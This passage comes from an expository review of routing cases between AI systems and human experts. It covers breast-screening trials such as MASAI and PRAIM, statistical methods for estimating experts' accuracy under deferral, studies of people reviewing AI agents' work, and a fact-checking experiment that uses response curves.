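The researchers also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from people screened for tuberculosis in Bangladesh, where it improved on three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, they fitted a very flexible deferral rule directly to the test cases. This should exaggerate the rule's benefit, but it still hardly helped. With those two systems, deferral based on the software's confidence could noticeably raise accuracy only if radiologists read the deferred X-rays better than they had read them before.

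A prospective study can have the same limitation as a simulation. In the Aberdeen study by de Vries and colleagues, the routine readers read the full list and could not see the AI's opinion. Only the extra review of examinations the AI flagged took place live.

### Simulations in the 2026 meta-analysis

Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, combined 13 studies covering about a million examinations. In the triage studies, cancer detection was about the same with AI as without it (ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.07), and recalls were 11% lower (ratio 0.89, 0.82 to 0.96). But four of the five triage studies were simulations on past data. The table gives the ratios for each study, calculated from its counts of cancers and recalls.

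| Workflow | Country | Design | Detection ratio | Recall ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI closes low-risk examinations | Sweden | Simulation | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| AI closes low-risk examinations | US | Simulation | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| AI refers uncertain examinations | Denmark | Simulation | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| AI refers uncertain examinations | Germany | Simulation | 1.03 | 0.92 |
| One or two readers by risk | Sweden (MASAI) | Randomised trial | 1.20 | 1.05 |

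The reduction in recalls comes entirely from the simulations. In MASAI, the only live study, recalls were slightly more common with AI, though the difference could be due to chance.

The design of some simulations largely determined their results. If the software only closes examinations and the researchers reuse the old readings of the rest, the simulation can only remove recalls and detected cancers, not add them. The Danish and German simulations could add both, because the software also recalled women itself. Sossavi and colleagues explain that the researchers had set their thresholds to preserve each programme's usual sensitivity, so the detection ratios cluster around 1. The pooled ratio of 1.02 is therefore weak evidence about how well radiologists read a sorted list.

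Sossavi and colleagues also cite a study of examinations on which AI and a radiologist disagreed. It found that simulating the final human decision underestimated AI's effect on both detection and recalls. They recommend using live decisions to set thresholds.

### The MASAI trial and Danish practice

The final results of the MASAI trial are the strongest evidence on a live triage workflow. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report them in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before a woman's next round or within two years of her last screening.

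| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of interval cancers was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This showed that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the trial's 20% margin, but not that it was better. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and radiologists did 44% less reading with AI, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. In an interim analysis of 80,033 women, the positive predictive value of recall (the share of recalled women who had cancer) was 28.3% with AI and 24.8% without (*The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*).

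These results are good, but the trial changed much more than the list. Most women had one reader instead of two. Radiologists saw the software's marks on examinations with scores of 8 to 10. They were supposed to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, which in effect lowered the threshold for recall in that group. Gommers and colleagues break sensitivity down by age, breast density and type of cancer, but those comparisons can't separate the effect of the list from those of the marks and the recall rule.

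The marks alone might have a large effect. Radiologists at a Spanish screening centre started seeing AI marks and scores but still read every examination twice. Detection rose from 5.8 to 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 5.4% to 6.1% (*Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*). This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed, but detection rose by more than it did in MASAI even though the reading list did not change.

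Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, compared Danish women aged 50 to 69 who attended screening before and after the introduction of AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives the main results:

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| False positives | 2.39% | 1.63% |
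| Positive predictive value of recall | 22.6% | 33.6% |

The reading workload fell by a third. A shift in the radiologists' thresholds alone can't explain both more detected cancers and fewer false positives, so the radiologists and AI together probably became better at distinguishing women with cancer from women without it. The higher predictive value follows from those two changes, so it isn't separate evidence of improvement.

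The Danish programme also combined sorting by risk with AI support for the readers. According to EMJ's *AI Enhances Screening Accuracy*, the team still planned to measure the separate effects of the sorting, the support and access to earlier mammograms. The women in the two periods may also have differed, since nobody assigned them at random.

### German results by risk group

PRAIM allows detection to be compared across the software's risk ratings. It covered 12 screening sites and 119 radiologists, who chose for each examination whether to use a viewer with AI. The viewer tagged examinations the software rated normal. If a radiologist called an examination normal that the software had rated highly suspicious, the viewer gave an alert and marked the suspicious area. The AI group included every examination for which at least one of the two radiologists used this viewer.

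Adjusted for differences between the groups, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. The positive predictive value of recall was 17.9% with AI and 14.9% without.

The alerts could explain most of the extra detections. Radiologists found 204 cancers after accepting an alert, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. The adjusted difference in detection rate between the groups was 1.0 per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues believe that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them, especially where only one of the two was using AI.

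The comparison group doesn't show how radiologists read an unsorted list, because some radiologists had in effect used AI to sort their own. They went through the examinations tagged normal in the AI viewer, which could present them one after another, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. That software had better tools for suspicious images and made it easier to share notes with colleagues. These radiologists knew that the examinations they read without AI were the ones it had not tagged.

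The next table gives the results by tag, without adjustment for differences between radiologists or sites.

| | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| **Tagged normal** | | |
| Examinations | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| **Not tagged normal** | | |
| Examinations | 105,848 | 93,915 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 15.7 | 12.5 |
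| Recalled | 9.2% | 7.0% |

Among the examinations tagged normal, radiologists detected cancer a little over half as often in the AI group as in the comparison group. The tag may have made them less careful, but the difference is at the border of statistical significance, with only 20 cancers in one group and 25 in the other. Radiologists may also have moved suspicious-looking tagged examinations to their usual software, which would have put more of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may discourage unnecessary recalls, but women with tagged examinations were recalled slightly more often in the AI group.

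Radiologists detected more cancers among the untagged examinations in the AI group than in the comparison group. Excluding the 204 cancers found after an alert lowers the AI group's rate from 15.7 to 13.7 per 1,000, still about 10% higher than the comparison group's. The software rated slightly more of the AI group's untagged examinations highly suspicious (3.7% compared with 3.3%), which could account for the remaining difference. These results show no sign that the radiologists' own detection fell. However, the unadjusted recall rates differ far more than the adjusted ones, so the groups evidently differed in other ways, and a modest fall could have gone unnoticed.

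Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if the software had closed every examination it tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group and recalls 15.0% lower. This calculation uses live readings made with AI, but it assumes that radiologists would read the untagged examinations just as well if they never saw the ones tagged normal. Data on interval cancers were not yet available, so the study can't show how many cancers the radiologists missed in either group.

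### What good overall results can hide

Sensitivity in MASAI was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, so any harm from the sorted list was smaller than the benefit from the AI's help. The sorting may still have done some harm. The trial results would be the same whether the marks and the recall rule raised sensitivity by 6.7 points and the sorting changed nothing, or they raised it by 10 and the sorting lowered it by 3.3.

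A loss would be hardest to notice among women with lower scores. Only about one in 2,000 of their examinations would show a detectable cancer, so the prevalence effect could lead radiologists to miss more of these cancers. If the Norwegian shares also held in Sweden, women with scores below 10 would account for about 7% of the cancers that screening detects, or 0.37 per 1,000 women screened with standard reading.

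If the radiologists in the AI group had missed half of those cancers, and all the missed ones had later been diagnosed as interval cancers, the rate of interval cancers would have risen by about 0.18 per 1,000. The trial's confidence interval includes increases of up to 18%, or about 0.32 per 1,000. Radiologists could therefore have lost half their sensitivity in this group without a detectable rise in interval cancers, even if the AI had prevented none elsewhere.

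Overall specificity could also have stayed at 98.5% because two changes cancelled out. Among women with a score of 10, the higher base rate of cancer could have led radiologists to lower their thresholds and raise more false alarms. But most other women had only one reader, which removed any false alarms that a second reader would have raised.

None of these studies isolated the effect of sorting. That would require a trial in which radiologists read examinations with the same scores and marks in both sorted and unsorted lists.

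## Estimating an expert's accuracy once routing has begun

Before a hospital switches on a router, its radiologist reads every kind of X-ray, but only as part of her ordinary list. Afterwards, her list contains only the X-rays deferred to her, so the hospital can observe how she reads under the new arrangement only on those cases. In the earlier notation, the hospital can estimate a(x; π₀) for all cases from the old data, but can estimate a(x; π) from the new data only where r(x) = 1. If the hospital can establish the true diagnoses, it can easily measure her present accuracy on the deferred X-rays. It is harder to learn how much of any change in her accuracy is behavioural, and how well she would read the X-rays that the model keeps, which the hospital needs to know before it changes the router.

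*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in online payments, where a model decides most purchases and fraud analysts review only the hardest few, perhaps 5%. Learning to defer normally needs a human answer for every training example, so the company can't retrain its router on the data the router produces. Mozannar and Sontag suggested filling in the missing answers with a model that imitates the human. Leitão and colleagues object that this fails when the analysts have seen only cases the first model found hard, because their answers on those cases don't reliably predict how they would answer the rest.

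The true answers can also be missing. If an analyst approves a purchase, the company eventually learns whether it was fraudulent, but if she declines it, the company never finds out. The company can still compare two analysts who receive random samples of the same list. If both decline 10% of purchases and one lets through less fraud, she is the better judge. But to measure either analyst's accuracy, the company would need another way to check the declined purchases. All the methods below need true answers for the cases they use.

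### Auditing the cases the model keeps

The simplest remedy is to send the expert a random sample of the cases the model is confident enough to keep, mixed in with the deferred ones. Her accuracy on the sample estimates how accurate she would be on all the kept cases if she read them on a similarly mixed list.

Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, worked out conditions for the reverse problem of estimating how a model would have done on the cases it declined to answer. They treat the hidden answers as missing data. For a radiologist, the first condition is that, among X-rays with the same recorded inputs, her chance of being right doesn't depend on whether the X-ray reaches her. This holds if the router uses only those inputs and a random draw, even if she also knows the patient's history. It fails if a nurse also sends her X-rays of patients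 who look unwell.

The second condition, called positivity, is that every case has some minimum chance of reaching the expert. If the router never sends a certain kind of X-ray to the radiologist, the hospital's data can't show how accurately the radiologist would read that kind. Choe and colleagues suggest that auditors and vendors agree on a minimum chance that a model answers any given case. A hospital could likewise set a minimum chance that any given X-ray reaches the radiologist.

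Choe and colleagues also assume that what happens to one case doesn't affect the answer to another. This is safe for a fixed model, but applying it to a radiologist again assumes a fixed expert, whose answer on one case doesn't depend on which other cases they read.

Palomba and colleagues consider random deferral impractical or unethical in systems like these. This is a good objection to randomly leaving uncertain cases to the model, but an audit gives a few patients an extra reading, so its main drawback is the time it takes the radiologist.

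### Weighting answers by the chance of seeing them

The expert's raw average over deferred and audited cases is too low as an estimate for all cases, because the hard ones are overrepresented. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this. If a case had a 5% chance of reaching her, it stands for 20 cases like it, so its answer counts 20 times:

$$\hat A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,D_i=1}\frac{C_i}{\lambda(x_i)}$$

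N is the total number of cases, D is 1 if the expert reads the case, C is 1 if she gets it right, and λ(x) is the chance that a case like x reaches her.

Take the earlier hospital with 1,000 X-rays, of which the router defers 200. Suppose it also sends the radiologist 5% of the other 800.

| | X-rays | She reads | She gets right | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred | 200 | 200 | 154 | 1 | 154 |
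| Kept by the model | 800 | 40 | 38 | 20 | 760 |

Her raw average is 192 out of 240, or 80%. The weighted estimate is 914 out of 1,000, or 91.4%. The weighted estimate is not very precise, since one more mistake among the 40 audited X-rays would have lowered it by two percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval extends five to six points either way.

The hospital can narrow the interval with a model that predicts, from each X-ray, whether the radiologist will be right. The hospital averages the predictions over all 1,000 X-rays and uses the weighted answers only to correct the predictions' errors. Choe and colleagues use this kind of estimator. It is called doubly robust because, with enough data, it is accurate if either the predictions or the chances λ are correct. A hospital that sets its own audit rate knows λ exactly, so poor predictions would only make the estimate less precise.

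### Comparing cases on either side of the cut-off

A hospital without audits can still learn from the cases closest to the deferral cut-off. Suppose the router gives each X-ray a score and defers it if the score is at least 0.60. X-rays scoring 0.59 and 0.61 should be nearly alike, but the model decides the first and the radiologist the second. If the model is right on 88% of those just below the cut-off and the radiologist is right on 84% of those just above it, deferral lowers accuracy near the cut-off by four percentage points, and the hospital should defer slightly fewer X-rays.

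Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design, and Palomba and colleagues adapted it to deferral. With s for the score and s* for the cut-off, it estimates the size of the jump in the whole system's accuracy:

$$\Delta_{\text{cut-off}}=\lim_{s\downarrow s^*}P(\text{right}\mid s)-\lim_{s\uparrow s^*}P(\text{right}\mid s)$$

The method doesn't need the expert's answers on the cases the model kept or the model's answers on the cases it deferred, so an outside auditor can use it even if the vendor withholds those answers. It assumes that if either the expert or the model handled the cases on both sides of the cut-off, their accuracy would not jump there. Nobody can test this directly, but Palomba and colleagues recommend checking for warning signs. A pile-up of scores just above the cut-off suggests that someone is manipulating them. Differences in traits such as patients' ages between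 the two sides are also suspicious, as are jumps in accuracy at made-up cut-offs.

In the synthetic data, the human was 35.6 points less accurate than the model at the cut-off for 20% coverage and 48.5 points more accurate at the cut-off for 60%. The combined system did best between 40% and 50%, where the difference in accuracy between human and model was statistically indistinguishable from zero, as it should be at the best cut-off. On the real datasets, most estimates were not significant, partly because so few test cases lay near the cut-off. A hospital would have the same problem unless it handled many X-rays.

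The estimate also applies only at the cut-off, so it gives no information about X-rays on which the model is very confident. With further assumptions, a hospital that had used two cut-offs with the same model and similar radiologists could estimate the difference for scores between the cut-offs.

Palomba and colleagues warn that an expert who puts extra effort into deferred cases would violate the assumption of no jump. The comparison would still describe how she now reads deferred X-rays near the cut-off, but not how she would read them without the router. Moving the cut-off would also change which other X-rays are on her list, and the method assumes this doesn't affect her.

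### How audits change the list

Audits change the mix of cases on the radiologists' list, and the hospital is trying to measure how that mix affects their accuracy. In the breast screening example, auditing 5% of the 7,000 closed screens would add 350 to the radiologists' 3,000 and lower the base rate of cancer from 1.9% to 1.7%, which is probably too small a change to matter. The change is much larger when the model decides nearly all cases. If fraud analysts review 50 of every 1,000 purchases, auditing 5% of the other 950 would add about 48, so audits would make up almost half of their list.

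The audit cases are mostly easy and legitimate. They could give the analysts a rest, remind them what an ordinary purchase looks like, and change how much fraud they expect. The audit therefore measures the analysts' accuracy on a list that includes audit cases. That is the right figure if the company keeps auditing permanently. If it stops after a month, the analysts will return to a list without audit cases, and nobody has measured their accuracy on that list.

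Audits can't show whether the list of cases a radiologist is given changes how she reads a given X-ray. The audited cases differ from the deferred ones, so a gap in accuracy between them may be due entirely to difficulty. Weighting removes the imbalance between the two groups, but she still read all the cases as part of the same list. To detect an effect of the list, the hospital has to compare her accuracy across different lists, using the same X-rays or random samples from the same pool.

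### Randomising whole work sessions

A hospital can measure the behavioural effect from the earlier decomposition by randomly assigning each work session to one of two arms. In the first arm, the radiologist reads the full list while the router marks the X-rays it would have deferred, without showing her the marks. In the second, she receives only the deferred X-rays. The behavioural effect is the difference between her accuracy on the marked X-rays in the first arm and her accuracy on the deferred X-rays in the second.

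Random assignment makes the two groups of X-rays alike on average, and because the sessions run over the same months, a change in staff or equipment affects both arms. Comparing the expert's accuracy on everything she read in each arm would reintroduce the composition effect.

The design assumes that one session's list doesn't affect the next, which is doubtful because the novices in the blast-cell study kept an old threshold for at least 120 images after the base rate changed. If the hospital alternated lists every half-day, the radiologist might use a compromise threshold in both arms, and the measured effect would be too small. Assigning lists by the week or leaving out the first part of each session would reduce this problem, but either would make the trial longer.

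For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of scored X-rays needed in each arm is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies in the two arms. To detect a fall from 77% to 72%, the hospital needs about 1,190 X-rays per arm. To detect a fall from 90% to 85%, it needs about 680.

The formula treats every reading as independent, but a radiologist who is tired one morning will do worse on all of that morning's X-rays. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of X-rays scored per session and ρ is the correlation between results within a session. With 20 scored X-rays per session and a ρ of 0.02, the 1,190 becomes about 1,640, or 82 sessions in each arm. If a full list has 100 X-rays and the router would defer 20 of them, radiologists in the full-list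 arm would read about 8,200 X-rays, most of which the model could have handled.

Using the same X-rays in both arms can reduce the number needed, because differences in difficulty cancel out. If one reading is right and the other wrong for only 20% of the X-rays, about 630 X-rays are enough before the correction for sessions. The two readings must be done by different radiologists, or by the same radiologist after a long gap, so that nobody remembers the image.

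The galaxy study by Pesenti and colleagues is a small-scale model of such a trial, since its randomised groups saw images from the same pools. The analysis accounted for differences in participants' ability and in the difficulty of the images. Simulations beforehand indicated that 210 participants would give an 84% chance of detecting a small effect. The researchers recruited 300 people and kept 226, after excluding those who had left the experiment's browser tab more than once. The 226 participants gave 33,900 answers, which are easy to collect online but would take radiologists a long time to produce.

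Detecting a change in sensitivity to a rare disease is even harder. Detecting a fall from 85% to 80% requires about 900 cancers per arm. In the breast screening example, only 57 of every 10,000 women have a cancer that the router would defer, so the full-list arm alone would need about 158,000 women, about 50% more than the whole MASAI trial. Simulations that reuse old readings are much cheaper, but they can't detect this change at all. The hospital could instead add known cancers to the radiologists' cases, as Evans and colleagues did, but their additions roughly tripled the share of cases with cancer, which could have changed how the radiologists read.

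### When people review the work of AI agents

Companies face the same measurement problem when a router decides whether a person should check the finished work of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps. READY, by Chatrath and colleagues, allows the reviewers' success rate a_h to depend on the router's confidence threshold τ. In its case study, sixteen AI systems answered 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated their confidence. For each system, the study used half of the cases to choose a threshold below which answers would go to a clinician, and the other half to test whether the system and clinician together reliably reached 76% accuracy.

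| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Lowest reviewer success rate that meets the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The two systems were almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence predicted its mistakes less well. No clinician reviewed these answers. The researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time at every threshold. When they assumed 80% instead, the share of cases sent to review, averaged over all the systems and a range of accuracy targets, rose from 53% to 76%.

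Measuring clinicians' real accuracy on the cases they review would take a fair number of cases. GPT-5.4's threshold sends 147 of the 375 test cases to review. If clinicians got 125 of those right (85%), they would seem to exceed the required 80.5%. But the lower 95% confidence bound would be about 79%, so the evidence would not meet the framework's standard.

The result would also apply only at that threshold. Chatrath and colleagues can try many thresholds on the same saved answers because the agent finishes before the router acts, so the threshold doesn't affect its work. They point out that when people intervene while the agent is still working, each policy has to be run or simulated separately. The same is true of each threshold when measuring reviewers, even if the agent has finished, because changing the threshold changes the list of cases they receive.

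Recent experiments suggest that 90% may be optimistic for some kinds of work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants readily noticed defects that made a check fail, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they were would not have revealed the problem.

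Skill and time both seemed to matter. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, and beginners fixed 17%. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time went to repairing the code.

Like *Looks Fine to Me*, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that such errors are hard to catch. In its three user studies, people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. They missed small but important errors when they saw a detailed log of its steps. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs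 alone and need to supervise the work as it happens.

The 39% from the programming study is not an estimate of a_h, because no router had selected the code. An escalation notice might alert reviewers much as a failed check does, which would raise their success rate. Their rate would fall if the router escalated only the subtlest work.

The order of the tasks may also have mattered. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The comparison involves very few people, and overall participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one. If the pattern is real, a reviewer's chance of catching a fault depends partly on what she has just seen, so her accuracy could differ between two routers that escalate the same work in different orders.

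## Choosing what to route from a measured human response

Measuring people's accuracy under every possible router would take far too long, even online. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) proposes measuring one curve and using it to predict how people would do under many routers. The method is simplest for questions with two answers, such as whether a statement is true or an X-ray is abnormal. Unlike the fixed-expert approach, it allows people to behave differently when the router changes the base rate.

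The response curve, V(x), is the probability that a person judges a case correctly after learning that it is positive with probability x. The disclosed probability must be calibrated, so that 70% of the cases labelled 0.7 are positive. Researchers measure the curve by showing people many cases with the AI's probability for each, and recording how often people are right at each probability.

The earlier radiologist with a d′ of 2, who always used the best threshold for the base rate, has a simple response curve. She is right 84% of the time when x is 0.5, 93% when it is 0.1 and 99% when it is 0.01. The general formula is the earlier one for accuracy, with x as the base rate:

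$$V(x)=x\times\text{sensitivity}(x)+(1-x)\times\text{specificity}(x)$$

Sensitivity and specificity depend on x because she moves her threshold when she learns x. If she kept the same threshold at every x, both would be constant and the curve would be a straight line.

### From the curve to a router

Let θ be the AI's calibrated probability that a case is positive, and let V(θ) be people's accuracy on deferred cases when they see θ. If people see θ for every deferred case, the router can treat each case separately. The AI would be right with probability max{θ, 1 − θ}, so the router should defer the case when V(θ) is higher than this probability.

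If people don't see θ, the most they can know is the share of positives among the deferred cases. Every deferred case then comes with the same probability, the average of θ over the whole set:

$$A_{\text{deferred}}=V\big(\mathbb{E}[\theta\mid\text{deferred}]\big)$$

Automating a different group of cases changes this average, and so changes how people judge all the cases that remain. Suppose the deferred set has an average probability of m, and the router adds one more case with probability θ. Differentiating the expected number of correct human answers shows that the new case adds

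$$V(m)+(\theta-m)\,V'(m)$$

where V′(m) is the slope of the curve at m. The router should defer the case if this exceeds max{θ, 1 − θ}.

The slope can lead to decisions that look wrong when each case is considered alone. In the fact-checking experiment described below, m was 0.57 under one policy, people were right on about 64% of the deferred statements, and the curve sloped upwards at that point. The policy deferred statements with a θ of 0.66, although the AI was right on 66% of those, and kept statements with a θ of 0.39, although the AI was right on only 61%. Deferring likely-true statements raises the share of true statements in the set, which gives people a more useful number to base their judgments on.

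The shape of the curve also determines whether to show people the AI's probabilities. In the experiment, people were right about 73% of the time when x was 0.24 and 79% when it was 0.81, an average of 76%. If they had seen only the midpoint, 0.525, they would have been right about 63% of the time. If the whole curve bends upwards like this, showing the exact probability is always best. But if people stop trying when the AI seems confident, the curve can bend downwards near its ends, and hiding some of the AI's information may then raise accuracy.

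### When the probability is enough

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the disclosed probability, not on how the system arrived at it or how the message is worded. For example, people would have to do equally well whether the AI rates every case at 0.7, or rates half of them at 0.5 and half at 0.9 and discloses only the average.

This holds for a rational person whose own evidence is independent of the AI's, given the true answer. It can also hold for people who aren't fully rational, such as those who trust themselves too much or work less hard when the AI is confident, as long as these reactions depend only on x.

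The assumption usually fails when people and the AI rely on the same evidence. If x is 0.5 because the software can't distinguish ill patients from healthy ones, a radiologist who relies on exactly the same signs in the X-rays can't either, and she is right half the time. If x is 0.5 because half the patients are obviously ill and the other half obviously healthy, she is always right. In the earlier breast screening example, software that used a genetic test would come much closer to satisfying the assumption than software that read the same image as the radiologist.

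### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested the method on 41,969 statements based on Wikipedia, 65.4% of them true. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment began in July 2024, and it had no internet access. Participants could search the web, and they learned the correct answer after each statement. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and more accurate probability estimates improved their chance of winning another $20.

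In stage one, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and saw the AI's probability for each one. They were right 73.5% of the time, about the same as if they had always chosen the answer the AI rated more likely (73.3%). But when the AI's probability was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time and the AI 50%. People did worse than the AI when its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, so the best policy was to automate those statements and defer the rest to people.

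Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI's probability was 0.5. Statements the AI is certain about may also be easier for people, so this difference doesn't show how much the AI's confidence reduced their effort. Stage two gives a better estimate, because each participant judged some randomly chosen statements with the AI's probability and some without it. Showing the probability saved 3.7 seconds per statement on average, or about 8%. It saved 7.0 seconds when the probability was above 0.75 and only 1.0 second when it was between 0.25 and 0.75.

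The reduced effort did little harm. The researchers estimated how often people would have been right using only the evidence they gathered themselves. Seeing the AI's probability lowered this figure by 0.1 percentage points overall and by 2.7 points on the statements that the AI rated below 0.25.

In stage two, the researchers used the curve to choose policies and predict their accuracy. In August 2024, they registered the five policies and their cut-offs in an amendment to *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, before recruiting 2,000 new participants in September. Each participant judged eight statements under each policy, in random order. The table shows the accuracy of the whole system, including on the statements the AI decided.

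| Policy | Predicted from stage one | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people see only the share of true statements among the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
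| People decide everything without AI help | 67.3% | 68.9% |

No prediction was wrong by more than 1.6 percentage points. The predicted ranking was also right, except that the third and fourth policies, which were almost tied, swapped places. Deferring the uncertain statements and showing people the AI's probability was 1.6 points more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. Most of that gain came from choosing which statements to defer, since showing the probability added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

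The close match for the two policies with automation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the AI decided more than half of the statements under each and the researchers already knew its accuracy on those. A two-point error in predicting people's accuracy would therefore have changed the total by less than one point.

The 73.5% in the third row is people's accuracy in stage one under the same policy. Two months later, new participants scored 1.2 points lower. They also worked a little faster, perhaps because they had more statements to judge. The response curve can evidently drift slightly even if the router and the task stay the same.

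### Comparison with a fixed expert

Neither the fixed-expert approach nor the effort-based method of Raghu and colleagues accounts for what people believe about the other cases. Agarwal and colleagues show how much these beliefs could matter using a one-sided policy, in which the AI may declare a statement true by itself but must leave every other decision to people, who don't see its probability. ChestLink works in much the same way, but declares cases "normal" rather than "true". Based on the response curve, the best such policy automates statements with a θ above 0.58.

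A fixed-expert calculation uses only the answers that people working without AI help in stage two gave to statements with a θ of 0.58 or less. Of these answers, 61.2% were correct. But these people were working on the full set of statements and knew that 65.4% of those were true. In the deferred set, judging by the curve, only about 40% would be true. People who knew this would answer "false" more readily, and their accuracy would be 65.3% according to the response curve.

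The experiment didn't include this one-sided policy, so nobody knows which figure is closer. The policy with three probabilities is a related test. It sorted statements into three groups by θ and showed people the share of true statements in each group, which was 24%, 57% or 81%. The table compares both methods for the lowest and highest groups.

| Share of true statements shown | Fixed-expert prediction | Response-curve prediction | Observed |
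|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 61% | 73% | 73% |
| 81% | 74% | 79% | 78% |

The response curve did much better on both groups, which is good evidence that people use the base rate when they know it. For the middle group, both methods predicted 64%. That group contains the same statements people judged under the second policy in the earlier table, where the AI decided the confident cases and people saw only the share of true statements. The test most like ordinary deferral therefore couldn't distinguish the two methods. A bigger shift in the base rate, as in the one-sided policy, would have been more informative.

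The groups in the three-probability policy also differed from a real deferred set. Each participant's eight statements could come from any of the groups, so no participant spent even an hour on a list in which only 24% of the statements were true.

If people kept their old thresholds because nobody told them about the new mix of cases, 61.2% would probably be the better prediction for the one-sided policy. The designer could therefore gain roughly four points by telling people the new base rate.

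### Why people did better than expected without AI help

The prediction was furthest off for people who worked without AI help. They knew only that 65.4% of the statements were true, so the researchers read their predicted accuracy off the curve at 65.4%, which gave 67.3%. Their actual accuracy was 68.9%, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level.

The likely cause is that people and the AI tend to find the same statements difficult. The researchers had measured the curve at 0.65 using statements that the AI rated near 0.65, so the AI was fairly uncertain about all of them. The full set has the same average, but it includes many statements on which the AI was confident. If those are also easier for people, people will do better on the full set than the curve predicts.

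The answers people gave without AI help provide more direct evidence. These people all had the same information about the base rate, so their thresholds should have been the same for every statement. If their evidence had been independent of the AI's, their accuracy would have followed a straight line when plotted against the hidden θ, but it didn't. People's assessments correlated with the AI's at 0.200 for false statements and 0.133 for true ones.

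These correlations are low, which helps explain why the error was small. If people's evidence had been exactly the same as the AI's, the prediction would have been 73.5%. The observed 68.9% is much closer to the 67.3% predicted from the curve.

If the AI and people find the same statements hard, 65.3% is probably slightly too low in the one-sided example, because the deferred set would include statements that the AI was confident were false. The fixed-expert figure reflects how hard each statement is for people but leaves out the change in their thresholds, while the response curve includes the threshold change but not the difficulty of each statement. A better prediction would account for both, for example by measuring people's accuracy while varying both the hidden value of θ and the base rate they see.

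### The estimate for a newer model

A designer who has measured the response curve can estimate, without recruiting anyone new, how a better AI would change the best policy. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, using 5,000 of the statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
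| Best policy | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share deferred under the best policy | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The best policy would still send about one statement in seven to people, but their answers would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points for GPT-4o. Most of the deferred statements have probabilities close to 0.33 or 0.69, where people are barely more accurate than the AI. If people made every decision, accuracy would fall by more than three points, even though they could see the AI's probability.

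Even the small gain from people may be an overestimate. The researchers checked 20 of the statements GPT-5.6 Sol had supposedly got wrong, and in 12 of them the official answer was wrong or ambiguous. The model's real accuracy is therefore probably well above 86.4%, which leaves people fewer errors to correct.

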